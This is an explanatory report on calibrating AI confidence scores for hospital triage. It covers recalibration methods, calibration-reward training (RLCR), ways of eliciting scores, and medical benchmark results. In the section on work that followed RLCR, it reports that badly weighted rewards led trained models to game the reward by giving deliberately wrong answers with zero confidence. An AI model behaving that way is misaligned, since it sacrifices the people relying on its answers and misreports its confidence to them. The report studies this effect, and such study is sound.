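The correction uses the same line that defines the calibration intercept and slope. A slope of A = 0.63 and an intercept of B = 0.15 match the highest and lowest of the three groups. For a score of 0.95, the new logit is 0.63 × 2.94 + 0.15 = 2.0, which converts back to 0.88. A score of 0.80 becomes about 0.74, slightly above the observed 0.72, because one line can't pass through all three points. The usual fitting method, which weighs all 1,000 cases, would set B at 0.11 and give 0.73. The advantage of a formula is that it also covers scores the hospital has rarely or never seen, such as 0.87.

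Temperature scaling needs only one number, the temperature T. It works on the model's raw scores for the possible answers, z, before the model turns them into probabilities:

new probability of answer k = exp(zₖ ÷ T) ÷ Σ exp(zⱼ ÷ T)

A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more equal, and a temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged. The answer with the highest probability stays the same, so accuracy can't change. With two possible labels, the method divides the logit of the score by the temperature. The best temperature for the assistant is about 1.46, which turns 0.95 into 0.88 and 0.80 into 0.72. But it lowers 0.60, which was already accurate, to 0.57, because a single temperature above 1 moves every score towards 0.5.

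| Scores printed | 0.95 becomes | 0.80 becomes | 0.60 becomes | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.060 | 0.175 | 0.66 |
| Grouping or isotonic regression | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.171 | 0.66 |
| Platt scaling | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.007 | 0.171 | 0.66 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.008 | 0.171 | 0.66 |
| 0.76 for everyone | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0 | 0.182 | 0.50 |

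All the corrections nearly eliminate the ECE, but the Brier score falls only from 0.175 to 0.171, because recalibration can remove only the calibration part of the Brier score, which was just 0.0045. The AUROC doesn't change because the corrections keep the scores in the same order. The 48 wrong labels among the top-scored cases still have the same score as the 352 correct ones, so no formula that uses only the score can separate them.

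The nurse still benefits, because she now knows that about 12 in 100 of the top-scored labels are wrong. The correction can also change what staff do. If the hospital requires a recheck of every label scored below 0.90, staff recheck the labels of 600 of the 1,000 patients before the correction and of all 1,000 afterwards.

The Brier score can fall much further when the original scores are badly calibrated. *Calibrated and explainable multiparametric MRI radiomics for differentiating tumor positive disease* describes a conventional model that distinguishes a returning brain tumour from the effects of treatment. Platt scaling cut its Brier score from 0.229 to 0.132 and its ECE from 0.275 to 0.084, while the AUROC stayed at 0.887. Isotonic regression lowered the AUROC to 0.871, which can happen when merging groups gives the same score to patients whom the model had ranked correctly.

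Platt scaling can make probabilities less useful for deciding whom to treat. *Performance of Large Language Models vs Conventional Machine Learning* tested language models that predicted sepsis, stomach cancer and acute leukaemia. Their raw probabilities clustered near 0 and 1, and recalibration brought their poor Brier scores close to those of the best conventional models. But Platt scaling squeezed the probabilities into a narrow band, which made them less useful than the uncorrected ones for treatment decisions in the two cancers. Beta calibration, a related but more flexible formula, gave the best overall results.

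If a model's confidence scores have no discrimination, recalibration can only make that obvious. Du and colleagues tested LLaVA-Med, an older medical image model, on three sets of questions and found an average ECE of 0.44 and an AUROC of 0.49. Grouping could reduce that ECE to nearly zero by replacing every score with roughly the model's average accuracy, but the scores would still be useless for finding errors.

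### Fitting and testing on separate cases

The ECE in the table had to be zero, because grouping replaces each score with the accuracy of the same cases on which the hospital then measures the ECE. If the assistant had given 1,000 different scores, the hospital could have put each case in its own group and replaced its score with 1 if the label was correct and 0 if it was wrong. The Brier score and the ECE would then both be zero, but the correction would be useless for the next patient.

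The risk of overfitting grows with the number of values the correction has to estimate. Guo and colleagues tested several methods on an image classifier with 100 categories, using 5,000 images to fit the correction and other images to test it. Temperature scaling, which estimates one number, cut the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%. Matrix scaling, a generalised form of Platt scaling that estimates about 10,000 numbers for 100 categories, raised the ECE from 16.5% to 25.5% because it overfitted the 5,000 images. The classifier is outdated, but the statistical problem is the same for any model.

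The hospital should therefore fit the correction on some of its cases and measure the result on others. If it splits the 1,000 cases in half, each half will contain about 120 wrong labels, below the standard of 200 for a precise calibration curve. The correction for a score of 0.60 would be based on only about 100 cases, so a true accuracy of 60% could easily be measured as 52% or 68%.

Cross-validation makes better use of a small dataset. The hospital divides the cases into, say, five parts, fits the correction on four, applies it to the fifth, and repeats this until every case has a new score from a correction that never used its outcome. It can then calculate all the metrics on the 1,000 new scores. All visits by the same patient should stay in one part, since otherwise the correction may be tested on patients whose other visits were used to fit it.

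Testing a correction on different cases from those used to fit it guards against chance patterns in the sample, but not against a change in the patients. Guo and colleagues assume that both sets of cases come from the same population. A correction fitted to last winter's patients may fail in summer, even if it performed perfectly on the test cases.

### Training a model to state calibrated confidence

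Recalibration does not change the model, so it cannot improve the model's discrimination. Training can improve it, because training changes which answers get high scores. The usual method for reasoning models is reinforcement learning. The model produces several answers to each question, and a program rewards the good ones, which makes similar answers more likely. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the model's stated confidence does not affect the reward.

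Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract a Brier penalty from this reward. They call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, or RLCR. With q for the stated confidence and y for the result, 1 or 0, the reward is:

reward = y − (q − y)²

If an answer has probability p of being correct, a stated confidence of q earns an average reward of 2pq − q², which is highest when q equals p. For an answer with a 70% chance of being correct, a stated confidence of 0.70 earns 0.49 on average, while 0.95 earns 0.43. When q equals p, the average reward is p², which grows with p, so the model also earns the most by choosing the answer most likely to be correct.

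*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) considers a user who accepts an answer only if its score reaches some threshold t. The user gains 1 − t from accepting a correct answer and loses t from accepting a wrong one. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, the user's gain is exactly half the RLCR reward. A model trained with this reward should therefore suit users whether they set a high or low threshold.

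Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions from the HotpotQA dataset that required facts from several paragraphs, after removing some of those paragraphs. They trained another copy on mathematics problems. The table compares RLCR with the ordinary reward for correctness.

| Test questions | Reward | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
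| HotpotQA | Correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.69 |
| Mathematics | Correctness | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.47 |
| Mathematics | RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| Six other datasets, after HotpotQA training | Correctness | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Six other datasets, after HotpotQA training | RLCR | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

Accuracy hardly changed on the kinds of question used in training, and discrimination rose from chance level to about that of the invented assistant. The reward improved calibration more than the extra reasoning did. Asking the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty before giving a score lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model reached 0.09 without this analysis.

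The results are weaker on unfamiliar questions, where the ECE of 0.21 is much better than 0.46 but more than three times that of the invented assistant. RLCR is also not always better than simpler methods. Damani and colleagues trained a separate classifier to predict whether an answer was correct, and on mathematics it matched RLCR's ECE and had a higher AUROC (0.78 against 0.67). None of the test datasets was clinical.

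### What has followed RLCR

Later research shows that training is sensitive to the balance between the two parts of the reward. With the Brier penalty alone, a model can earn a perfect reward by giving a certainly wrong answer and stating zero confidence. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) observed this in training in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*. A small model's accuracy on easy mathematics problems was 95% with the correctness reward and almost zero with the Brier penalty alone.

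Doubling the penalty in RLCR can make a deliberately wrong answer score better than an honest one. An honest answer with a probability p of being correct then earns p × (2p − 1) on average, which is negative when p is below one half. On a version of HotpotQA with missing sources, accuracy fell from 63% to 53% on easy questions and from 21% to 10% on hard ones. With the original weight, accuracy stayed close to its level under the correctness reward. A triage model trained with the doubled penalty might deliberately give wrong suggestions for difficult patients, for whom staff most need good ones.

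Tan and colleagues also designed rewards that make scores err on the low side, which a hospital might prefer to overconfidence. The most conservative reward worked well on some datasets but cut accuracy from 53% to 33% on easy problems in one mathematics set.

Another obstacle is that models rarely state low confidence. Wang and colleagues found that three recent small models gave a confidence score below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of responses, even though many of their answers were wrong. Reinforcement learning can only reward scores that a model actually states, so a model that almost always states 0.95 gets hardly any evidence that 0.60 would have earned a higher reward. After RLCR training, one of the models was 39% less accurate on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 10% lower.

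The problem can prevent any progress. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports an attempt with an RLCR-style reward in which average confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93 for 437 training steps, while accuracy varied between 69% and 81%. The researchers had done little tuning, so this result shows only that the method can be hard to get working.

To address this, Wang and colleagues show the model a wide range of scores before reinforcement learning begins. They had it answer each training question 50 times and gave every answer a target score halfway between the success rate on that question and the answer's own result (1 if correct, 0 if wrong). For example, if 60% of the attempts at a question succeed, a correct attempt gets a target of 0.80 and a wrong one 0.30. They then trained the model on equal numbers of examples for each target. On mathematics, this preparation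 lowered RLCR's average ECE from 0.14 to 0.09 and raised its AUROC from 0.82 to 0.86. On general questions, the ECE fell from 0.31 to 0.18, which is still high.

Other successors change what the model scores or how it reports the score. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the confidence the model expresses in its reasoning, and *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to state one score before reasoning and another afterwards. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) trains a separate readout so that the model doesn't have to state the score in generated text. The Brier penalty may be unnecessary when other rewards serve the same purpose. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds rewards for answering many questions within a set tolerance for errors. With those rewards in place, removing the Brier term had little effect or even helped.

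Medical applications have begun with images. *CARE* (2026) trains a model on questions about medical images with a reward that penalises high confidence in wrong answers. However, it takes the model's confidence from token probabilities rather than from a number the model outputs in its answer.

The invented hospital probably couldn't use any of these methods itself. They require access to the model's internal parameters, which suppliers of commercial models seldom give, and the hospital has only 1,000 cases, while Damani and colleagues used 20,000 questions. It could buy a model that a supplier has trained this way, but *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) stresses that RLCR encourages calibration but doesn't guarantee it. The hospital would still have to check the scores against its own patients' outcomes, and might need to correct them too.

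## Ways to get a score from a language model, and their record on medical questions

Getting the raw score from the model in a different way might make it better at separating right answers from wrong ones, which recalibration can't do. Some methods need only the text the model writes, while others need access to its internal calculations.

### Asking for a number

The simplest method is to ask the model for a confidence score. The model can give the score in the same reply as its answer, or the software can send back the question and the finished answer and ask for a rating. Boie and colleagues used a follow-up prompt that included the answer and asked for a score from 0, "definitely uncertain", to 100, "definitely certain". That scale isn't quite a probability, because someone who guesses among four options is as uncertain as possible but still has a 25% chance of being right. *Benchmarking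 the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by asking for a percentage for every option, with the percentages adding up to 100.

Stated confidence works with any chatbot and requires only a few extra tokens. Its main weakness is that models use very little of the scale. In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025) asked nine models 2,522 questions from the United States medical licensing examination. The typical score was between 90 and 100 for every model, and most scores were multiples of five. GPT-3.5's median score was 100, but only 60% of its answers were correct.

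A model's stated confidence is also only weakly related to its internal probabilities on average, according to *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026), which compares the two across 30 models and eight classification tasks. Models with extra training in following instructions often stated higher confidence, and their calibration was worse.

### Reading the token probabilities

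If the answer is a single letter, as in a multiple-choice test, the software can use the probability the model assigns to that letter as the confidence score. This takes one run of the model and no extra question.

Longer answers are harder to score, because the probability of the whole text shrinks with its length. Averaging the token probabilities avoids this, but it can hide a low probability on an important token. Suppose the model writes "This patient can safely wait", with one token per word. Four of the words had a probability of 99% each, but "can" had only 60%, because the model might instead have written "needs" and recommended urgent care. The average is 91%, even though the word that determined the recommendation had a probability of only 60%.

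The method also works only if the supplier's interface returns the probabilities. Bentegeac and colleagues had to leave out Claude and Gemini in 2024 because their interfaces did not. *Reasoning‐optimised large language models reach near‐expert accuracy on board‐style orthopaedic exams* relied on stated confidence because not all of its models supplied token probabilities.

When a model writes a reasoning trace before its label, the label's probability measures how well the label fits the trace. If the trace ends with "so he can wait", the label "can wait" gets a probability near 100%, even if the trace contains an error or half of all runs would have concluded "emergency".

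Another way to use token probabilities is to ask the model whether its answer is true. The software shows the model the question and its answer, then reads the probabilities of the tokens "True" and "False". If these are 0.60 and 0.20, with the remainder on other tokens, the score is 0.60 ÷ (0.60 + 0.20) = 0.75. This works for answers of any length because the verdict is a single token. But if the model answered wrongly because it lacked a fact, it still lacks that fact when it checks the answer. The scores may also vary little, as did the yes-or-no probabilities that Gao and colleagues obtained in a similar way from two older models.

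### Repeating the question

Sample agreement needs no special access. The software sends the same prompt several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and counts how often each answer appears. The most common answer is the final answer, and its share of the runs is the score.

That share ignores how the other runs differ from one another. Han, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases*, give the example of five runs that produce either AAABB or AAABC. Agreement is 60% in both, but the answers in AAABC are more scattered. Entropy measures this scatter:

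H = −Σ pᵢ × log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of runs that gave answer i. The entropy H is 0 when all runs agree. Han and colleagues convert H into a score from 0 to 1, calculated as 1 − H ÷ log₂ k, where k is the number of possible answers. With five possible answers, five runs that answer AAABB score 0.58, and five that answer AAABC score 0.41.

Free text needs an extra step because two runs can give the same answer in different words. Semantic entropy first groups the answers by meaning and then calculates the entropy of the groups. Another language model often does the grouping, and its mistakes affect the score. Putting "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" in separate groups makes the answers look more uncertain than they are, while merging "angina" with "heart attack" hides a disagreement that matters to the patient.

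The most serious weakness of repetition is that a model can make the same mistake every time. If an error comes from a false belief or from a fact missing in the nurse's notes, it will probably recur in all ten runs and produce a score of 100%. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* reports this kind of overconfidence in several models, including OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1. The models' runs agreed far more often than their low accuracy justified.

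Repetition is also slow. In the study by Han and colleagues, one run of GPT-5 on an ultrasound case took 71 seconds on average, and 20 runs took 29 minutes. A hospital could do the runs in parallel to shorten the wait, but it would still pay for all of them.

### One patient, three scores

These methods can give very different scores for the same case, such as the 61-year-old man with discomfort after dinner. All the numbers in this example are invented. When asked for its confidence, the assistant prints 95, which gives a score of 0.95.

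To get the token probability, the software asks the model for a single letter, A for "emergency" or B for "can wait", without a reasoning trace. The model's raw scores are 2.5 for A and 4.0 for B. Ignoring all other tokens, the probability of B is e⁴·⁰ ÷ (e⁴·⁰ + e²·⁵) = 0.82.

To measure sample agreement, the software runs the full prompt ten times. Four replies are "can wait", two are "not urgent", one is "safe to sit in the waiting room", two are "emergency" and one is "needs a heart tracing now". The most common wording appears in only 40% of the runs. When the replies are grouped by meaning, seven support "can wait" and three support "emergency", so the agreement is 0.70.

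The same ten runs have a semantic entropy of 0.88. The maximum for two labels is 1, so the entropy score is 1 − 0.88 = 0.12. Seven of the ten runs still support the label, so this score does not mean the label has a 12% chance of being right. Entropy can rank answers but needs recalibration before it can serve as a probability.

The nurse could therefore see 95%, 82% or 70% beside the same label. The lowest score isn't necessarily the most trustworthy, because 70% would be much too low if the assistant were right in 95% of cases like this one.

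### Training a classifier or asking another model

While a model processes text, it produces thousands of internal numbers for each token. A developer can record these numbers at the end of many answers, mark each answer as right or wrong, and train a small classifier on the results. The classifier then uses the numbers from a new answer to estimate the probability that it is right. Gao and colleagues' embedding classifiers worked in much the same way but predicted a disease.

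A classifier trained on a model's internal numbers can pick up information that never reaches the text, but it requires access to those numbers and a set of answers known to be right or wrong. The classifier may also learn peculiarities of its training questions that don't apply to other patients. If the supplier releases a new version of the model, the developer has to retrain the classifier because the internal numbers will mean something else.

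Testoni and Calixto (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, tried a version that needs only the visible reasoning trace. They counted its tokens, its self-directed questions and its uses of "Wait", which often precedes a revision in the reasoning. They fitted a simple regression on 40% of their examination questions to turn the three counts into a score, then tested it on the rest. The table shows the AUROC, followed by the ECE, for common medical specialties.

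| Method | DeepSeek-R1-70B | s1.1-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, ten runs | 0.84, 0.05 | 0.86, 0.07 |
| Counts from the trace | 0.79, 0.01 | 0.77, 0.04 |
| Probability of the whole answer | 0.69, 0.10 | 0.77, 0.13 |
| Average token probability | 0.66, 0.17 | 0.74, 0.16 |

Counting words in one trace ranked the answers less well than running the model ten times, but it took a tenth as many runs. Its low ECE is less impressive, because the regression was fitted to how often answers were correct on questions from the same datasets. The other methods had no such correction, and might have matched its ECE if they had been recalibrated.

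A hospital can also have a different model rate the answer, using only the text of the question and the proposed answer. The second model either scores the proposed answer or answers the question itself, so that software can check whether the two answers agree. In CliniCARE-Bench, the majority verdict of three AI systems was less reliable when one of them disagreed.

But models trained on similar text may share the same mistakes. Omar and colleagues warn that combining several overconfident models may amplify the error instead of correcting it. A rating also has the same weaknesses as stated confidence if the second model simply writes a number.

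### Comparisons on medical questions

Bentegeac and colleagues compared stated confidence with the token probability of the chosen letter, using the same answers for both. They tested how well each score separated right answers from wrong ones.

| Model | AUROC of stated confidence | AUROC of token probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.1-70b | 0.58 | 0.84 |
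| GPT-3.5 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 0.51 | 0.71 |

Token probability also did better than stated confidence for the other four models. Suppose a reviewer checks every GPT-4o answer that falls below a score's best cut-off. Using token probability, she reads about 28% of the answers and finds 87% of the errors. Using stated confidence, she reads about 38% and finds 74%. Both results look slightly better than they should, because the researchers chose the cut-offs on the same questions.

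Most of this difference does not show in GPT-4o's Brier scores, which were 0.09 for token probability and 0.10 for stated confidence. GPT-4o was right 89% of the time, so assigning 89% confidence to every answer would also have given a Brier score of about 0.10. The smaller models did much worse. Gemma 2-9b had the highest Brier score for token probability, 0.35, and Phi-3-Mini had the highest for stated confidence, 0.42. Both are worse than the 0.25 that would result from assigning 50% confidence to every answer.

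All nine models date from before 2025, so these figures are out of date. Token probability may also have lost its advantage. Bentegeac and colleagues told the models to give a letter and a number "with no additional comment", so the letter's probability reflected an answer given without written reasoning. Current models usually write a reasoning trace before answering. Testoni and Calixto let their models write long answers, calculated token scores over the whole text, and found that the scores had poor calibration and discrimination.

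They took their prompt for stated confidence from an older comparison that used open questions, like those a clinician faces. In that study, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two Llama models answered questions on 200 published hospital cases and 105 new scenarios, plus 418 examination questions with the answer options removed. Physicians graded the answers. With 15 runs per question, sample agreement reached an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.79 on diagnosis for three models and 0.68 for Llama 3, where stated confidence did better. On treatment questions, the AUROC for sample agreement ranged from 0.56 to 0.75. These models are also from before 2025.

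Calibration depended heavily on how the researchers measured agreement. In one version, GPT-4 counted how many of the 15 answers matched. In another, software turned each answer into a list of numbers and measured how close the lists were. Closeness ranked the answers slightly better, but nearly all its scores fell between 0.8 and 1.0, because two medical answers look fairly similar even when they name different diseases. GPT-4's count was much closer to the actual accuracy.

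Testoni and Calixto broadly confirmed the advantage of asking a question repeatedly, using ten open models and 1,810 questions from 11 specialties. They shuffled the answer options in every run so that a preference for option A wouldn't be mistaken for certainty. Semantic entropy was the best method overall, even for most of the small models. But calibration and discrimination often diverged. The scores from Llama-3.2-3B, the smallest model, were the best at separating right answers from wrong ones but among the worst calibrated. In paediatrics, DeepSeek-R1-70B answered 89% of the questions correctly and Llama-3.1-70B answered 85%, yet the Llama model's scores were better calibrated.

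Models with extra medical training had no general advantage. Llama3-OpenBioLLM-70B was the most accurate on questions about procedures and operations, with 72% correct, but its confidence scores on those questions had the worst calibration and discrimination of all the models compared.

Testoni and Calixto also tried conformal prediction, which replaces the single answer with a set of answers. The method uses past questions to calculate how many options the set must include to contain the correct one in, say, 90% of cases. For the invented assistant, a set with both "emergency" and "can wait" would indicate that the model is uncertain between them. DeepSeek-R1-70B's sets contained the right answer for 94% of the questions, with 1.18 options on average. Llama-3.1-70B's sets contained it for 86%, and they missed the 90% target in every specialty. The method guarantees its target only on average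 over similar questions, so the results can fall short when the questions change.

### Agreement and stated confidence in newer models

The ultrasound study by Han and colleagues includes three reasoning models from late 2025. The researchers took 94 multiple-choice cases, each with images and a short history, from a Korean teaching website and ran each model 20 times on every case. On the first run, Gemini 3 Pro answered 74% of the cases correctly, GPT-5 67%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 49% and the older GPT-4o 44%. The median score among the website's human users, mainly radiologists and trainees, was 59%.

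They also devised a hybrid score that multiplies an answer's share of the runs by the model's average stated confidence in that answer. Suppose the model answered in seven of the ten runs that the 61-year-old man could wait, with an average confidence of 90%. The hybrid score is then 0.70 × 0.90 = 0.63. The table again gives the AUROC before the ECE.

| Model | Stated confidence, first run | Sample agreement | Hybrid |
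|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.53, 0.21 | 0.79, 0.17 | 0.83, 0.12 |
| GPT-5 | 0.72, 0.18 | 0.74, 0.21 | 0.77, 0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.71, 0.34 | 0.67, 0.30 | 0.68, 0.19 |
| GPT-4o | 0.60, 0.47 | 0.58, 0.41 | 0.63, 0.36 |

Gemini 3 Pro is the only model for which asking repeatedly was clearly better than asking once. For Claude, a single stated score did at least as well as 20 runs. With 94 cases, each AUROC is uncertain by about ±0.1, which is more than most of the differences in the table.

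There are two reasons to be cautious about the hybrid score's low ECE. First, the researchers devised the score after collecting the data and tested it on the same 94 cases. Second, the hybrid score can't exceed the sample agreement, because it multiplies that agreement by a number no greater than 1. All four models were overconfident, so almost any method that lowered their scores would have improved the ECE. If a model's agreement were already well calibrated, the hybrid would make its scores too low.

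Taking the most common of ten answers also raised Claude's accuracy from 49% to 55%. The other models did not improve significantly. Han and colleagues judged that about ten runs were enough for stable scores, which took about 16 minutes of computing per case for GPT-5.

None of these comparisons tested the true-or-false question, a classifier on the model's internal activity, or ratings by another model, so the evidence doesn't show how those methods rank against the others on medical questions.

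### The record of stated confidence

Most hospitals that buy a commercial model will be able to use stated confidence, so how well it works alone matters. The older results are discouraging. Omar and colleagues tested 12 models from before 2025 on 655 examination questions, each in three wordings. Average confidence was 76.1% for correct answers and 74.4% for wrong ones. Llama-3-70B had the largest gap, 5.9 points. *Across Generations, Sizes, and Types, Large Language Models Poorly Report Self-Confidence* (Naderi and colleagues, 2026) tested 48 models on 300 gastroenterology questions. Even the best-calibrated ones, o1-preview, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all from before 2025, had Brier scores of 0.15 to 0.20 and an AUROC of about 0.6.

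How high the scores were depended heavily on how the researchers asked for them. GPT-4o was overconfident in most studies, but when Omar and colleagues had it divide 100% among the answer options, its average confidence was 63% and its accuracy was 74%.

Boie and colleagues report better calibration for models from 2025. GPT-5 was the most accurate of their six models, with 91.1% correct, and its ECE was 0.063, almost as low as Claude Sonnet 4.5's. Gemini 2.5 got 90.4% correct, but its ECE was 0.094. Smaller versions of GPT-5 had an ECE of about 0.09. The researchers did not measure discrimination, so these figures don't show whether the scores can be used to find errors.

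*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished general multiple-choice questions about physical situations, precise calculations, the exact words of well-known books and facts that nobody could know without having been there. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best (lowest) Brier scores, both 0.103. Gemini answered 83% of the questions correctly, so it would have scored 0.143 by giving 83% confidence every time. Its better score shows that its confidence helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

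This may be harder in medicine than the test suggests. A quarter of the questions were unknowable by design, and a model can recognise such a question without assessing its own answer. A triage note rarely contains such a clear sign that the label might be wrong. Five of the 15 models scored worse than 0.1875, the Brier score expected from guessing among four options and reporting 25% confidence. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small and recent model, had the worst score, 0.367. GPT-5's score improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at the standard setting, but was 0.121 at high effort.

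Recent tests on medical images and heart tracings are less encouraging. *ECG-based detection of occlusion myocardial infarction* tested ChatGPT and Gemini on recognising a blocked coronary artery from a heart tracing, a task that matters in emergency departments. ChatGPT's average confidence was 75.1% when it was right and 72.7% when it was wrong. Gemini's was 93.9% when right and 92.7% when wrong, and its Brier score was 0.400, far worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always reporting 50%. In *Confident but Unreliable* (2026), a test of open models on brain scans, Gemma-4-12B was the most accurate model, but its average confidence in its wrong answers was 96.8%, the highest of any model tested.

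A score with a poor ECE can still be useful. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Multimodal Large Language Models for Four-Class Benchmark* compares 200 answers each from Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini Pro 3 on blistering diseases of the mouth. Claude's ECE was 0.25 and Gemini's 0.08, yet their Brier scores were almost equal, at 0.104 and 0.109. The Brier score includes miscalibration, which accounts for at least 0.06 of Claude's score, given its ECE of 0.25, but only about 0.01 of Gemini's. Recalibration could therefore bring Claude's Brier score down to roughly 0.04 but Gemini's only to roughly 0.10, so a hospital that chose the model with the lower ECE would probably have picked the less useful one.

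### From examination questions to patients

Multiple-choice questions are good for comparing methods, because researchers can test every method on the same questions and check the answers against a key. They can also show that a score is useless. If a model states the same confidence for right and wrong answers even on an examination, a hospital has little reason to expect its confidence to be more informative when it works from a hurried triage note.

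A good result on a multiple-choice examination is much weaker evidence. The correct answer is always among the options, so a model can find it by eliminating the others, but a patient's disease may be one that nobody has suggested. Han and colleagues excluded 236 of the website's 330 cases because they had no answer options. In the older comparison with open questions, GPT-4 named the right diagnosis in only about a third of the published hospital cases.

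Whoever writes an examination question has also decided which findings matter and left out most of the rest. In an emergency department, someone has to work out what to ask, and the evidence changes as results arrive. Managed Healthcare Executive's *Overcoming the overconfidence problem* (2026) describes tests on 29 written cases in which models did well on the final diagnosis but were persistently weak at keeping a broad list of alternatives. A confidence score for the final answer doesn't reveal that weakness, and a doctor needs the alternatives most when that answer is wrong.

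The models may have seen public questions in training, which would raise both their accuracy and their agreement between runs. Han and colleagues checked for this by comparing cases published before and after February 2025 and found no significant difference. With only 22 newer cases, they could have missed a moderate difference.

Even a percentage that is accurate on an examination doesn't carry over to patients, because it depends on how hard the questions are. Answers with the same score might be right 88% of the time on an examination but 75% of the time among patients with vague symptoms. The hospital can use examination results to decide which scores to try, but it has to compare those scores on its own 1,000 cases. Sample agreement with ten runs per case requires running the assistant 10,000 times.

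## Why a score that is right on average can be wrong for one reasoning path

The invented hospital has corrected its assistant's top score from 0.95 to 0.88, because 352 of the 400 past labels with that score were right. Suppose the hospital also logged how the assistant reached each label. In 300 of the 400 cases, the assistant retrieved a guideline that matched the patient's complaint. In the other 100, it found no such guideline and answered using only what the model had learned in training.

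| Reasoning path | Cases | Correct | Accuracy | Corrected score | Score minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guideline retrieved | 300 | 285 | 95% | 88% | −7 points |
| Answered from memory | 100 | 67 | 67% | 88% | +21 points |
| Both | 400 | 352 | 88% | 88% | 0 |

The 88% score is seven points too low for labels based on a guideline and 21 points too high for labels from memory. The errors cancel because three times as many labels are based on a guideline (300 × 7 = 100 × 21), so these 400 cases add nothing to the ECE even though neither path is 88% accurate.

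### Two different probabilities

A calibration check estimates P(correct | score), the probability that an answer is correct given its score. *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* also defines calibration using only the score, so a score can be calibrated even if accuracy differs widely between the reasoning paths that lead to it. The nurse is looking at one label that the assistant reached by one path, so she needs P(correct | score, path).

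A weighted average connects the two probabilities:

P(correct | score) = Σ P(path | score) × P(correct | score, path)

The assistant's average accuracy is 0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.67 = 0.88. Accuracies of 100% and 52% on the two paths would give the same average, so nobody can work out either path's accuracy from the 88% alone.

The average also depends on how often the assistant takes each path. Suppose a new model version searches for guidelines less often, and the mix reverses to 100 labels based on a guideline and 300 from memory. Accuracy falls to 0.25 × 0.95 + 0.75 × 0.67 = 0.74, while the screen still shows 88%. Of the 400 labels, 104 will be wrong, rather than the 48 a nurse would expect from the displayed score.

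This calculation assumes that each path's accuracy stays the same when the mix changes. Whether that holds depends on why the mix changed. If the guideline library is down for a day, the model will also label patients with common complaints from memory. Those patients may be easier to assess, so the accuracy from memory could rise above 67%.

For the same reason, the table doesn't prove that retrieving a guideline makes a label more accurate, since the cases without a matching guideline may be harder. In *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (She, Deng and colleagues, 2026), retrieved documents raised an open model's accuracy on specialist medical questions from 14.8% to 26.0%, still far below the 72.2% it reached on ordinary licensing questions without documents.

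### Real examples of hidden differences

*Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, 2026) reports a similar split in a small open model's answers about computer security, even after the confidence scores had been calibrated by topic. Among answers with scores between 70% and 80%, the average score was 76.1% and the accuracy was 74.7%, so the scores looked well calibrated.

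The researchers then had another language model label the reasoning traces. When a trace considered several plausible answers, the final answer was correct 50.0% of the time, compared with 90.6% for the other traces. The average confidence scores were almost the same, at 75.6% and 76.4%. The groups were small, with about 34 and 53 answers, but chance is very unlikely to explain a gap of 40 points.

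Retrieved documents can have an even larger effect. In *When Evidence Conflicts*, Han, Lan and Kilicoglu (2026) gave six open models 920 yes-or-no health questions with a correct web page, an incorrect one or none. The table shows the averages across the models.

| Document supplied | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 91.6% | 0.057 | 0.81 |
| None | 82.4% | 0.151 | 0.67 |
| Incorrect | 42.5% | 0.456 | 0.48 |

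Having a document is much better than having none if the document is correct, and much worse if it isn't. The hospital's log records whether the assistant retrieved a matching guideline, but not whether it was up to date. The labels could be 95% accurate overall even if a small group based on old guidelines is usually wrong.

Tool calls can also change how far a score can be trusted. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) looked at questions that a small model got wrong both with and without a tool. On one set of factual questions, the model's average confidence in these wrong answers rose from 88% without search to 95% after it was trained to use web search. On a set of mathematics problems, it fell from 97% to 89% after the model was trained to run computer code.

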